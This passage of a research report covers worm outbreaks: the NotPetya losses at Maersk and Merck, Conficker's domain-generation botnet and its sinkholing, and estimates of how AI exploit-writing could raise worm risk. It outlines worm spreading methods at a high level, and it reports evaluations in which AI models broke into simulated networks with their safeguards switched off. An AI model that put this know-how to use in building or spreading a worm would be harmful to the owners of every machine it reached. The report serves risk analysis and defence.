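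The most serious loss was Active Directory, the Microsoft system that stores a company's user accounts and controls who may log in to what. Maersk kept copies of it on servers called domain controllers, which continually updated one another so that if one broke down, the others could take over. But all of them ran Windows on the same network, so NotPetya disabled every one that was online. Geer and colleagues had warned in 2003 that identical spares could fail together in this way.

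One copy survived in Lagos because a 48-hour power cut had disconnected the server that held it. The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its jet to collect him and the drive. Banks estimates that this copy shortened the recovery by up to four weeks. Maersk had other backups, but the index of their contents was on an infected server.

Maersk employees, with some 10,000 extra people from Deloitte and IBM, then reinstalled the company's systems from scratch. In ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, the chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, says they set up 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, though Powell says nine. Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online, which probably includes restoring less urgent systems.

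Customers noticed less disruption than these losses suggest. According to Crosignani and colleagues, Maersk's volume fell by only 20%, because staff handled the other 80% by hand. Banks adds that 95% of containers arrived on time. Port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. Banks credits the ports' cooperation to Maersk's openness about the attack. The harm would have been greater if ports had insisted on their usual procedures, or if staff hadn't known how to work without computers.

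The size of the loss is less clear. In August 2017 Maersk (2017) told investors to expect a loss of $200 million to $300 million. In November, *World's biggest shipping company counts cost of cyberattack* (2017) reported a range of $250 million to $300 million. In 2019 Banks put the lost revenue at $350 million, and in 2025 he gave a cost of $700 million excluding lost revenue. The range Maersk gave investors is the best supported, though it may leave out later spending on new systems. A loss of $300 million was about 1% of Maersk's 2017 revenue, but almost as much as the $356 million underlying profit in its *2017 Annual Report*.

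### Merck and the war exclusion

At Merck, NotPetya interrupted manufacturing, research and sales, and the company could not fill some vaccine orders. Crosignani and colleagues put the cost at about $670 million in 2017, including lost sales. Merck later claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, according to Carrier Management (2023), an insurance trade publication.

The company held 26 policies that covered "all risks" of damage to its property, including damage to data. They provided up to $1.75 billion in coverage beyond the first $150 million of losses. Most of the insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultants had concluded that people working for Russia had very likely carried out the attack.

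A trial court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and the appeal court agreed in May 2023. By then several insurers had settled, leaving eight insurers and $699 million in dispute. The insurers argued that the exclusion covered any unfriendly action by a state, but the appeal judges held that it required some connection with military action. They described the target as "a noncombatant firm that provided accounting software updates" (quoted in Sams, 2023, *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*). The trial judge had also noted that insurers knew about cyberattacks by states and had not changed the wording to exclude them. Neither court needed to decide whether Russia was responsible. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could rule.

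The dispute decided who paid for the damage, and it may also affect who pays next time. *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), by the law firm K&L Gates, reported that insurers were proposing new wording for war exclusions. If such exclusions become common, a company could bear the whole cost of damage from a worm that a government had aimed at someone else.

### Losses among the victims' customers

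Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, economists at the US Federal Reserve, set out to measure the knock-on losses to companies that traded with NotPetya's victims. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for companies that NotPetya had hit directly. They left out companies in Ukraine and Russia, and ended up with eight that were listed on stock exchanges and had usable records of their trading partners:

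| Company | Reported cost | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Interrupted production, research and sales |
| FedEx | $400 million | Delays at its European delivery business, which still used manual processes six weeks later |
| Maersk | $300 million | Halted bookings and disrupted ports |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Disrupted food distribution |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Halted production and shipping at some sites |
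| Nuance | $92 million | Interrupted dictation services for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Delayed sales and cut off mail at some sites |
| WPP | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully connected |

The costs add up to about $1.8 billion. WPP, an advertising group, had assets worth well over half of Maersk's but reported a twentieth of Maersk's loss. Like Banks's guess about administrator rights, this suggests that internal barriers can limit the damage after a worm gets in.

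The economists then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies. They compared each customer's or supplier's profits from 2014 to 2018 with those of similar companies in the same industry and country that did not deal with a victim. For example, they might compare a Maersk customer with a company of similar size that used another shipping line. The two groups' profits had followed similar paths before the attack, which makes it more likely that NotPetya caused the later gap.

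After the attack, the customers' annual operating profits fell by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their assets. A typical company in the sample earned a profit of about 5% of its assets, so the drop was roughly a quarter of normal profits. Customers with one to four suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Suppliers of the eight victims had no statistically significant loss, perhaps because they could still make deliveries or sell to someone else. The effect did not reach the customers' own customers either.

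Most of the affected companies absorbed the shock by using their cash and borrowing more, and did not cut jobs or investment compared with similar firms. The economists note that the disruption was temporary and came while the economy was growing and credit was easy to get. A similar worm during a financial crisis could have forced some of these companies to cut back, which might have passed the losses further along the supply chain.

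Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the victims' customers lost $7.3 billion, four times as much as the victims themselves. This figure is less certain than the finding that customers lost money, although they call it conservative. The paper's published averages reproduce $7.3 billion if customers lost 1.3% of their *profits*, but the statistical result was a fall of 1.3 percentage points relative to *assets*, which is much larger. Applying that result directly to the same companies would imply a loss of nearly $120 billion a year, over ten times the usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost. That is not credible either. The result is an average that weights all companies equally, and a company with $100 billion in assets probably did not lose the same percentage as a small firm that depended on one supplier.

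The study therefore gives good evidence that customers suffered, and that those with few alternative suppliers suffered most, but the fourfold multiplier is much less certain. Even so, NotPetya clearly harmed companies that a scan for infected machines would have missed.

### An attack aimed at Ukraine

In February 2018 the United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya, as Meyer (2018) reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*. Crosignani and colleagues attribute it to Russian military intelligence, which they say wanted to paralyse the networks of Ukrainian banks, companies and government bodies. The encryption was deliberate, so damage to Ukrainian computers was the purpose of the attack.

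The choice of M.E.Doc largely limited the first infections to organisations that did business in Ukraine. But many of these were branches of multinational companies, whose internal networks connected them to offices in other countries. The worm spread to at least 64 countries. It also infected Russian companies, including Rosneft (the country's largest oil producer), the lender Home Credit and the steelmaker Evraz.

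How much of the foreign damage was accidental is open to debate. Crosignani and colleagues write that the worm spread "inadvertently" beyond its target. But the attackers had been able to collect information from infected systems for weeks, and could have learned that some belonged to foreign companies. They may have accepted the damage, or even welcomed it as a warning against doing business in Ukraine. The Russian infections are harder to explain this way, and suggest that the attackers did not fully control where the worm spread.

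Their precautions applied mainly to how NotPetya entered a company. Once it was inside, its spread depended on which computers were connected and what the stolen logins allowed. A company with one infected server in Ukraine could lose computers in every country where it operated.

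## Conficker and the survival of worms after containment

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected about 10 million machines, some fifteen times as many as NotPetya, but did far less damage to each. Within a few months defenders had largely cut it off from its makers, but it was still spreading on some industrial networks in 2026. WannaCry and NotPetya, by contrast, did most of their spreading within a day.

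### How Conficker spread and received orders

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let attackers take over a Windows machine without any action by its user. Conficker began exploiting the flaw four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that for most of 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour probed one set of monitored addresses, mostly because of older worms. As Conficker spread, the figure rose to 115,000 by 9 the next morning.

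About 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then Conficker's makers had released a second version, B, which could also infect patched machines. It guessed weak passwords on shared folders and copied itself onto USB sticks, so it could reach computers with no internet connection. It switched off Windows updates and common antivirus programs.

Conficker's makers were building a *botnet*, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator. Botnets of the time usually fetched instructions from a few fixed internet addresses, which defenders could block. Conficker instead computed a new list of 250 random-looking domain names every day and tried to contact them. The makers could compute the same list, so they could send instructions to the whole botnet by registering just one of the names. They used encryption to stop anyone else who registered a name from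 taking control.

### Registering the names first

Researchers soon worked out how Conficker generated its lists of domain names, so they could predict the names for future dates. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the registries that manage endings such as ".com" formed the Conficker Working Group to register or block the names before Conficker's makers could use them.

The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008. It ran out of money after about two weeks, and Srizbi's makers regained control. This time ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, waived its fees. When the Working Group announced itself on 12 February, it had already registered every name for the next ten days. It pointed the names to *sinkholes*, servers that recorded which machines connected but sent them no commands.

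The makers responded with version C, which generated 50,000 domain names a day from 1 April, under the endings of more than 100 countries and territories. The Working Group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries that managed these endings to help, and most agreed. Each copy of version C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so a single name that the Working Group missed would have reached about 1% of copies that day, whereas one missed name could reach almost all copies of the earlier versions. The Working Group missed names used by the earlier versions on 10 and 17 March, and nearly a million machines in all moved to version C.

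The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. The members said their biggest success was keeping Conficker's makers from controlling the botnet, and their biggest failure was in cleaning up infected machines. At least five million machines were still infected a year after the outbreak. One member called the clean-up an "absolute failure", while others thought it had never been a realistic goal.

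Blocking Conficker's domain names required cooperation from a few hundred people and organisations, while removing the worm required action on millions of separate computers. Each copy could also keep spreading without orders, and a self-copying agent might be able to do the same. In May 2009, with the blocking in place, the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some that their owners had already cleaned.

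The Working Group therefore had to keep blocking domain names for as long as many copies survived. For version C alone, that meant about 18 million names a year. Some national registries said they would stop, and several members of the Working Group, most of them volunteers, described burnout.

### Six years of sinkhole records

The sinkhole logs also provide an unusually long record of a worm's decline. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analyses the logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Conficker's makers had abandoned the botnet early in this period and the patches were already available, so the later decline mainly reflects how quickly people cleaned or replaced their machines.

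The logs recorded internet addresses, which are an unreliable guide to the number of machines. A German home connection typically received a new address every 24 hours, so one computer could look like seven over a week, while a Dutch connection might keep the same address for months. The researchers reduced this problem by counting the different addresses seen in an average hour. This missed computers that were switched off but allowed a fairer comparison between countries. They then divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

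In the typical country, infections peaked around the end of 2010, when Conficker had probably run out of vulnerable machines. After that the reproduction number was below 1, and infections fell by a roughly constant percentage each week:

**infections after *t* weeks = *H* × e^(−γ*t*)**

Here *H* is the number at the peak and γ is the weekly decay rate. In the median country γ was 0.009. The half-life is the time at which e^(−γ*t*) equals one half:

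**half-life = ln 2 / γ = 0.693 / 0.009 = 77 weeks**

It therefore took about a year and a half to halve the number of infections. The rate varied considerably among the 62 countries in the study:

| Speed of decline | γ per week | Fall per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.005 | 23% | 2.7 years |
| Median | 0.009 | 37% | 1.5 years |
| Fast | over 0.013 | over 50% | under 1 year |

Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study. At the median rate of decline, infections would fall from a million to a thousand after ten half-lives, in about 2029, and to one in about 2044. The actual decline would probably slow, because a growing share of the remaining infected machines would be in the countries that clean up most slowly.

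### Why clean-up campaigns made little difference

Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had national programmes against botnets. The programmes typically collected reports of infected machines, passed them to internet providers and helped owners remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries. If the programmes had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about 54% of the time. With only six such countries, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit.

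The programmes worked with consumer internet providers, whose networks held between 64% and 89% of the infected machines in these countries in 2010. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to providers. The providers may have done little with it, since a botnet that nobody controlled seemed a low risk. Two North American providers notified their customers, but some customers ignored repeated warnings and others soon caught the worm again. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response had taken place before the centre opened in 2010.

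Differences in how people used and maintained their computers explained much more, at least about the size of the outbreak. Among users of Windows XP and Vista, peak infection rates were about 5.5 times as high in countries with a lot of unlicensed software as in countries with little, after accounting for general technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turned off automatic updates because they feared an update would disable them. Finland, which had notified owners of infected machines since 2005, had consistently low infection rates. Finland is only one country, but its record suggests that a clean-up system may help more if it exists before a worm arrives.

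In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista. People with infected computers were apparently slower than average to replace or upgrade them. Much of the decline may have come from owners throwing out old computers without knowing about the infection.

Conficker gave the owners of infected computers little reason to suspect anything, because it limited its use of processing power and bandwidth. People had noticed the Morris worm because it overloaded machines. Even owners who cleaned a computer could reinstall Conficker by plugging in an infected USB stick, and one stick could reinfect a company's whole network. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, reported that various organisations had found the worm back on cleaned computers after restarting them.

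Version C shows how much reinfection may have mattered. It could update itself but apparently could not infect new machines. The number of addresses with version C fell from over a million in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December, halving about every five months. Infections with the older versions, which could still spread, levelled off at several million that year.

Machines with an inactive worm were also exposed to other attacks. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker logs with those of GameoverZeus, a more recent botnet, and found that 15% of the addresses with GameoverZeus also had Conficker, or 6% when they compared the logs day by day. Each botnet had infected only a small percentage of broadband subscribers, so the overlap was much larger than chance would produce. Providers that ignored Conficker because it had no operator left many machines vulnerable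 to other criminals.

### Conficker and WannaCry in recent years

Later figures are less consistent. DomainTools, an internet security company, reported over 700,000 infected addresses nearly seven years after Conficker appeared, which is close to the number expected from the median decay rate. But CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reported that another company, Trend Micro, had counted over 2.5 million infections in 2017.

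Trend Micro's figure does not necessarily mean that Conficker had started growing again. It is one company's total for a year and may count the same computer more than once. eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* notes that security companies often report different figures because they have different customers. The most recent count, in HKCERT's *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季*, covers only Hong Kong. HKCERT, the city's computer emergency centre, found 130 infected machines in the third quarter of 2024, down from about 168 in the previous quarter.

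If the worldwide total had fallen at the median rate since 2014, about 3,000 infected machines would remain in late 2026, or about 40,000 at the slow rate. Both figures exclude machines on isolated networks, which sinkholes cannot count because those machines cannot connect to them.

Many old infections are on such networks. Carhart and Hoff, investigators for the security company Dragos, report in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026) that Conficker is still spreading at factories and other industrial sites, and that it is not unusual for one site to have between 10 and 70 different old infections. In 2016 Conficker turned up at the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany, the subject of Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

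The operators of these sites often know that their computers are out of date. A control system may have to run for decades, and its supplier may forbid changes or no longer exist. Even when the supplier approves a patch, the operator may be able to stop production to install it only once or twice a year. Current antivirus programs often do not run on computers this old, and visiting technicians can bring the worm back on a laptop or USB stick. Cleaning is also risky, and *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that badly handled clean-ups have almost put companies out of business.

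WannaCry has survived on industrial networks too, nine years after Marcus Hutchins registered the web address that stopped it elsewhere. Isolating a network from the internet is normally a sensible precaution, but it also prevents copies of WannaCry from reaching that address, so they keep spreading. According to Carhart and Hoff, some variants spread without encrypting files, which makes them easier to overlook.

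The paper is good evidence that both worms have survived, but not of how common they are. It does not estimate how many machines are infected worldwide, and Dragos sells help with such problems.

### A botnet that was hardly used

Conficker's only known use was for ordinary spam and fraud, though some security researchers feared in 2009 that its makers could use it to disrupt whole countries or the internet itself. In April that year, a new version of the worm delivered two programs to machines with version C. One sent spam, and the other displayed false virus warnings and sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. The new version was set to remove itself on 3 May. The Rendon Group suggests that the makers had rented out the botnet to other criminals.

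Asghari and colleagues write that close to a million people bought the fake software, and that police later arrested several people linked to the $72 million operation. Conficker can't have been responsible for all of these sales, because only about a million machines had version C and nearly every owner would have had to pay. The total probably includes buyers the sellers reached in other ways. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), a study of the Dutch clean-up programme, states that nobody had detected any large-scale malicious use of Conficker.

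The makers' restraint has no confirmed explanation. The Rendon Group thinks attention from journalists and security experts may have scared them off, and Microsoft had offered $250,000 for information leading to their arrest. Other researchers suspected that the botnet was a decoy or that its makers were waiting for a buyer.

The Working Group's blocking made the botnet harder to use but does not fully explain why the makers stopped. Copies of version C could pass updates directly to one another without domain names. The makers had sent updates this way in April and could probably have done so again. That fits the theory that they feared arrest, though they may also have lost interest.

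Conficker did much less harm than NotPetya because its makers never ordered it to destroy anything, but its survival has caused some damage. Carhart and Hoff have handled several cases where old worms and viruses made ageing Windows computers unstable and interrupted industrial operations, even though often no one was controlling the programs anymore.

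## How much skill a damaging worm requires

The worm objection to the bounded-harm claim assumes that worms were simple, which is true of some worms but only of parts of others. A criminal group built Conficker and defended it for months against a worldwide team of specialists, which took far more skill than ILOVEYOU required. A worm may need an exploit, code that finds new machines and copies the worm to them, and a payload. The people who released a worm did not always write all three.

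### Where the parts came from

| Worm | Exploit | Spreading code | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Morris's own, partly for known flaws | Morris | None |
| ILOVEYOU | None, because recipients opened the attachment | Onel de Guzman's script | File damage in the same script, plus a separate password thief |
| Slammer | Based on sample code by David Litchfield, the researcher who found the flaw | An unidentified author | None |
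| WannaCry | EternalBlue, from the National Security Agency (NSA) | North Korean hackers | The same hackers, who installed it through another leaked NSA tool |
| NotPetya | EternalBlue and EternalRomance, both from the NSA | Russian hackers, with the free password tool Mimikatz | Disk encryption that resembled an earlier program, Petya |

ILOVEYOU best fits the assumption that a damaging worm takes little skill, since a student's script spread worldwide without any exploit. Slammer's author built on sample exploit code that Litchfield had presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2002, and so did not have to discover the flaw or write an exploit from scratch.

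The NSA had already done the hardest part of creating WannaCry and NotPetya. Its analysts spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind EternalBlue and writing the exploit, according to press reports that Halstead and Righetti cite. Nobody has published the team's size, but pay and overheads for one to five people would have come to between $182,000 and $910,000.

The rest of WannaCry took less work than its exploit, EternalBlue. Halstead and Righetti assume that one to five people worked on the rest for three to five months, or 3 to 25 person-months. If the team was the same size, EternalBlue took about 12 to 60 person-months. That is only two to four times as much labour, but far fewer people could have written the exploit.

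The timing of WannaCry's release shows how much the EternalBlue exploit mattered. On 9 February 2017, security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that had no way to spread. Its makers released the finished worm in May, four weeks after the exploit leaked.

### The elite-exploit bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti conclude that getting elite exploits is the main obstacle for anyone who wants to build a worm like WannaCry. Prices support this conclusion, since brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, while a payload like WannaCry's now sells for about $1,000. In 2016 Google offered $200,000 to anyone who could break into Android phones knowing only their phone numbers and email addresses, but the six-month contest received no viable entries.

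Exploits have also become harder to write. EternalBlue alone gave an attacker full control of a machine, but modern systems confine each program, so an attacker would now probably need to chain three or four exploits. With the help of an AI model, Halstead and Righetti searched Google's list of previously unknown flaws that attackers had used. They found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five in 2025. States and spyware companies had used nearly all of them, and none came from a low-skilled hacker. Nobody has checked this analysis independently, and the list leaves out exploits that are still secret.

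A worm's author needed more than an exploit. After EternalBlue leaked in April 2017, anyone could download it. Thousands of lone hackers had the opportunity, and some would probably have been willing, but the two worms that did great damage both came from states. An unknown developer combined seven leaked NSA tools into a worm called EternalRocks within a month of the leak, but it had no destructive payload, and the developer withdrew it after a few weeks of press attention. Lone hackers may have run out of time, since most owners would have patched their machines within about three months.

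A damaging worm does not always need an elite exploit. NotPetya spread through Maersk's network with an administrator's stolen login, even though Maersk had installed the patch for EternalBlue. Reviewers of the GovAI study suggested that a worm could also combine many weaker exploits, or infect the computers of people who visit a popular website. The evidence that skill is a bottleneck is strongest for worms that, like WannaCry, must break into strangers' computers over the internet.

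### Who wrote the large worms

The study's other main evidence is the record of who wrote worms. Johansmeyer's dataset lists 17 major worms, 13 from between 1999 and 2004. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight of those 13 to low-skilled authors, though they mark five as uncertain. They attribute another to a group of Indian hackers and leave four unassigned. Criminal groups released Storm Worm in 2007 and Conficker in 2008. The only worms in the dataset since 2009 are WannaCry and NotPetya, both of which used leaked state exploits.

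Calleja and colleagues estimate that the average malicious program in their sample took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten in 2018. Sasser took only two person-months in 2004, even though its exploit meets the definition of elite. A low-skilled author could therefore release the kind of worm at the time that later required a state's help.

The dataset has serious weaknesses. It includes a worm only if a public source claims it caused more than $800 million in damage, and these sources rarely explain their figures. Where they disagree, Johansmeyer uses the highest figure. At one congressional hearing in 2003, damage estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

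These inflated figures may distort the trend. Halstead and Righetti argue otherwise because they see no reason for the inflation to have changed over time, but their appendix gives a reason to think it did. Many of the largest early estimates came from one consultancy, mi2g, whose figures imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of American organisations found that losses from computer crime grew only 1.6-fold. If estimates were most inflated in those years, too many early worms would have passed the $800 million threshold, and the later decline would look steeper than it was.

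Infection counts from other sources still suggest a real decline. Eight worms released between 2000 and 2004 each infected about half a million machines or more. Only NotPetya has done so since 2009. However, the dataset ends in 2023, so it doesn't include the Shai-Hulud outbreaks in software packages.

### A model of the risk

To estimate what would happen if AI removed the bottleneck, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class they estimate its capability (the chance that a typical member could build a data-damaging worm within a year) and its willingness (the chance that at least one member would release such a worm if able to). These are their central estimates without further progress in AI, with capability split into two parts:

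| Attacker | Could develop an elite exploit | Could do the rest, given an exploit | At least one would be willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | about 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Professional working alone | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Team of 10 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State-level team of 100 | 33% | about 100% | 4% |
| Leading state with a team of 1,000 | 95% | about 100% | 3% |

The attackers most willing to release a worm are the least able to build one. The survey respondents disagreed with the paper most about willingness. For teams of ten, the paper estimated it at 4%, while the median expert estimated 60% and the median forecaster 90%.

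Multiplying across a row gives *p*, the chance that this class of attacker releases a major worm in a given year. The model then combines the classes:

**expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack**

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. In the study's example, a 20% chance of an attack that would cost $10 billion gives an expected damage of $2 billion a year. The model covers only the year's first major attack, because that attack might prompt better security or inspire imitators.

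Using the table's figures, the yearly chance of such an attack is 2.9% from leading states and 1.3% from other state-level teams. The remaining classes together add less than 0.1%, for a total of about 4%. Two such attacks happened between 2009 and 2025, a historical rate of about 13% a year. The table's estimates may therefore be too low, though two events are very little evidence.

The study then supposes that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers (the table's second row) to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, it assumes that the AI model has no safeguards and that anyone can download it. Changing only that row's 0.1% to 25% raises its yearly chance from almost zero to just 1.7% (0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85), because the chance of doing the remaining work is still 8%. But an AI model that can write elite exploits could probably help with the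 remaining code too. If it raised the 8% to 50%, the yearly chance would be about 11%.

The model may understate the danger because it treats everyone in a class as equally skilled. The survey respondents estimated that this class contains 10,000 to 100,000 hackers. If a quarter of them could write elite exploits and 8% of those could do the rest, 200 to 2,000 people could build a worm, and it might take only one of them. Halstead and Righetti write that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers in each class.

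### What the forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, of whom some were cybersecurity experts and others were "superforecasters", who had done well in forecasting tournaments. In the first wave, in July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 experts replied. In the second, in December 2025 and January 2026, 13 superforecasters and 4 experts replied. Participants read a 16-page summary of the research that left out the authors' own estimates, and received about $700 on average.

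The first wave gave these median estimates for 2026:

| | No further AI progress | AI enables elite exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, experts | about 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The risk model gave a smaller increase, of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, for the first attack alone.

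The respondents' estimates of how much the risk would increase deserve more weight than their dollar totals. Data-damaging worms cost an average of about $1 billion a year from 2009 to 2025, and Halstead and Righetti find the respondents' starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible. The respondents agreed that elite exploits would raise the risk several times over. But there were few respondents, the experts were people Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some of them had commented on drafts of the study.

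The median respondents thought developers could reduce the risk by keeping a model's weights private and training it to refuse such requests, or by giving selected defenders four months' access before an open release. Several respondents doubted that four months would be enough to find and patch so many flaws.

All these estimates leave out worms that change their own code after release, so they do not cover AI-driven worms such as the one Guan, Blanchard and colleagues describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*.

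### How well AI writes exploits now

At the time of the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. According to Halstead and Righetti, this changed quickly. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in Firefox, and the model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. In spring 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos, produced 181 from the same flaws. In another test, Mythos wrote exploits for 18 of 21 newly disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

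How quickly an attacker gets an exploit matters because Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry all exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. An attacker who has an exploit within an hour could use nearly all of that time.

None of the exploits Anthropic reported met every condition for an elite exploit. The closest remotely took full control of computers running the FreeBSD operating system, without any action by a user, but too few machines run FreeBSD for the exploit to qualify. Anthropic at first limited access to Mythos to about 150 vetted organisations.

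In the survey, the median expert expected AI to enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both years for each group). Halstead and Righetti now consider these forecasts conservative. They find it hard to rule out that a version of Mythos with open weights and no safeguards would already enable this.

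Models have improved further since then. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, tests them on simulated company networks. Mythos was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026). The tests had no security staff to evade, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

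Breaking into one network over several hours is a different task from writing an exploit that works on ten million machines. The security company Irregular runs a test closer to the second task, in which models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, which Irregular also calls "Elite", though its definition may differ from GovAI's.

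For low-skilled attackers, open-weight models matter most, because users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. The stronger of the two, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 and matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short tasks. On simulated networks, it only matched a model from November 2025. It was therefore four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models in 2025.

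If that gap had held, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match Mythos's jump. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, but Opus 4.6 produced only two Firefox exploits.

### Borrowed skill or a simple carrier

The record since 2009 gives some support to the argument that worms looked simple only because experts had done the hard part. The two worms that did great damage in that period both relied on rare skill, and worms made without it stayed small.

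Nobody could have measured this borrowed skill beforehand. A test of WannaCry in February 2017 would have found a program that could encrypt files but not spread. It became dangerous because other people published an exploit that its developers could use without becoming more skilled.

To account for borrowed exploits, a developer could give an AI agent every publicly known exploit during a test. That would better measure what the agent could do, but it would miss any exploit that leaked or that a stronger model wrote after the test. Patching limits this danger, since a borrowed exploit loses most of its value within months. The lone hackers of 2017 apparently could not build a damaging worm in that time, but an agent that already knew how to copy itself would need only the exploit.

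## Why no worm has reached catastrophic scale

WannaCry and NotPetya combined leaked state exploits with payloads that encrypted data, yet neither came close to causing $100 billion of damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that they caused about $1 billion and $10 billion, respectively. Either something reliably keeps worms below catastrophic scale, or the world has been lucky so far, in which case the record offers little reassurance about self-copying AI agents.

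### How people arrive at the totals

Two large reinsurance companies keep databases of what hurricanes and earthquakes cost, but worms have no equivalent. The closest is a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) describes its latest version, which draws on 93 cost estimates for 24 major cyber events. Many of the estimates come from list articles written for a popular audience. Ten events have only one estimate, or several identical ones that may share a source. One estimate for NotPetya, $8 billion, came from an off-the-cuff remark Johansmeyer himself made at an insurance workshop.

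The largest early figures mostly go back to the consultancy mi2g, which never published its method. *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a 2004 message on a network operators' mailing list, gives mi2g's cost estimates for ten worms. Dividing three of them by the infection counts that Halstead and Righetti collected gives implausible results:

| Worm | Estimated cost | Machines infected | Cost per machine |
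|---|---|---|---|
| Mimail (2003) | $11.5 billion | 21,000 | $548,000 |
| MyDoom (2004) | $22.6 billion | 500,000 | $45,000 |
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | $8.8 billion | 50 million | $176 |
| NotPetya (2017), for comparison | $10 billion | 670,000 | $15,000 |

Mimail was an email worm that attacked anti-spam websites and did not destroy files. Its infection count would have to be 37 times too low for its cost per machine even to match NotPetya's. ILOVEYOU, the only one of the three early worms that overwrote files, has the lowest calculated cost per machine.

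The $65 billion figure for SoBig, which Halstead and Righetti reject, probably comes from mi2g too. Mi2g estimated SoBig's cost at $37.1 billion, which would become $67 billion after 20 years of inflation at the 3% rate Johansmeyer assumes.

Halstead and Righetti also compared mi2g's figures with the survey in which losses from computer crime grew only 1.6-fold between 1999 and 2003. If the dataset's total for 1999 is right and losses grew at the survey's rate, worms and similar attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, not $120 billion. Even the 1999 total may be too high. One source estimates Melissa's damage at over $1 billion, while Melissa's creator admitted in a plea agreement to causing more than $80 million.

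Johansmeyer (2024) argues in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that the early figures are probably not exaggerated, but the costs per machine make that hard to accept.

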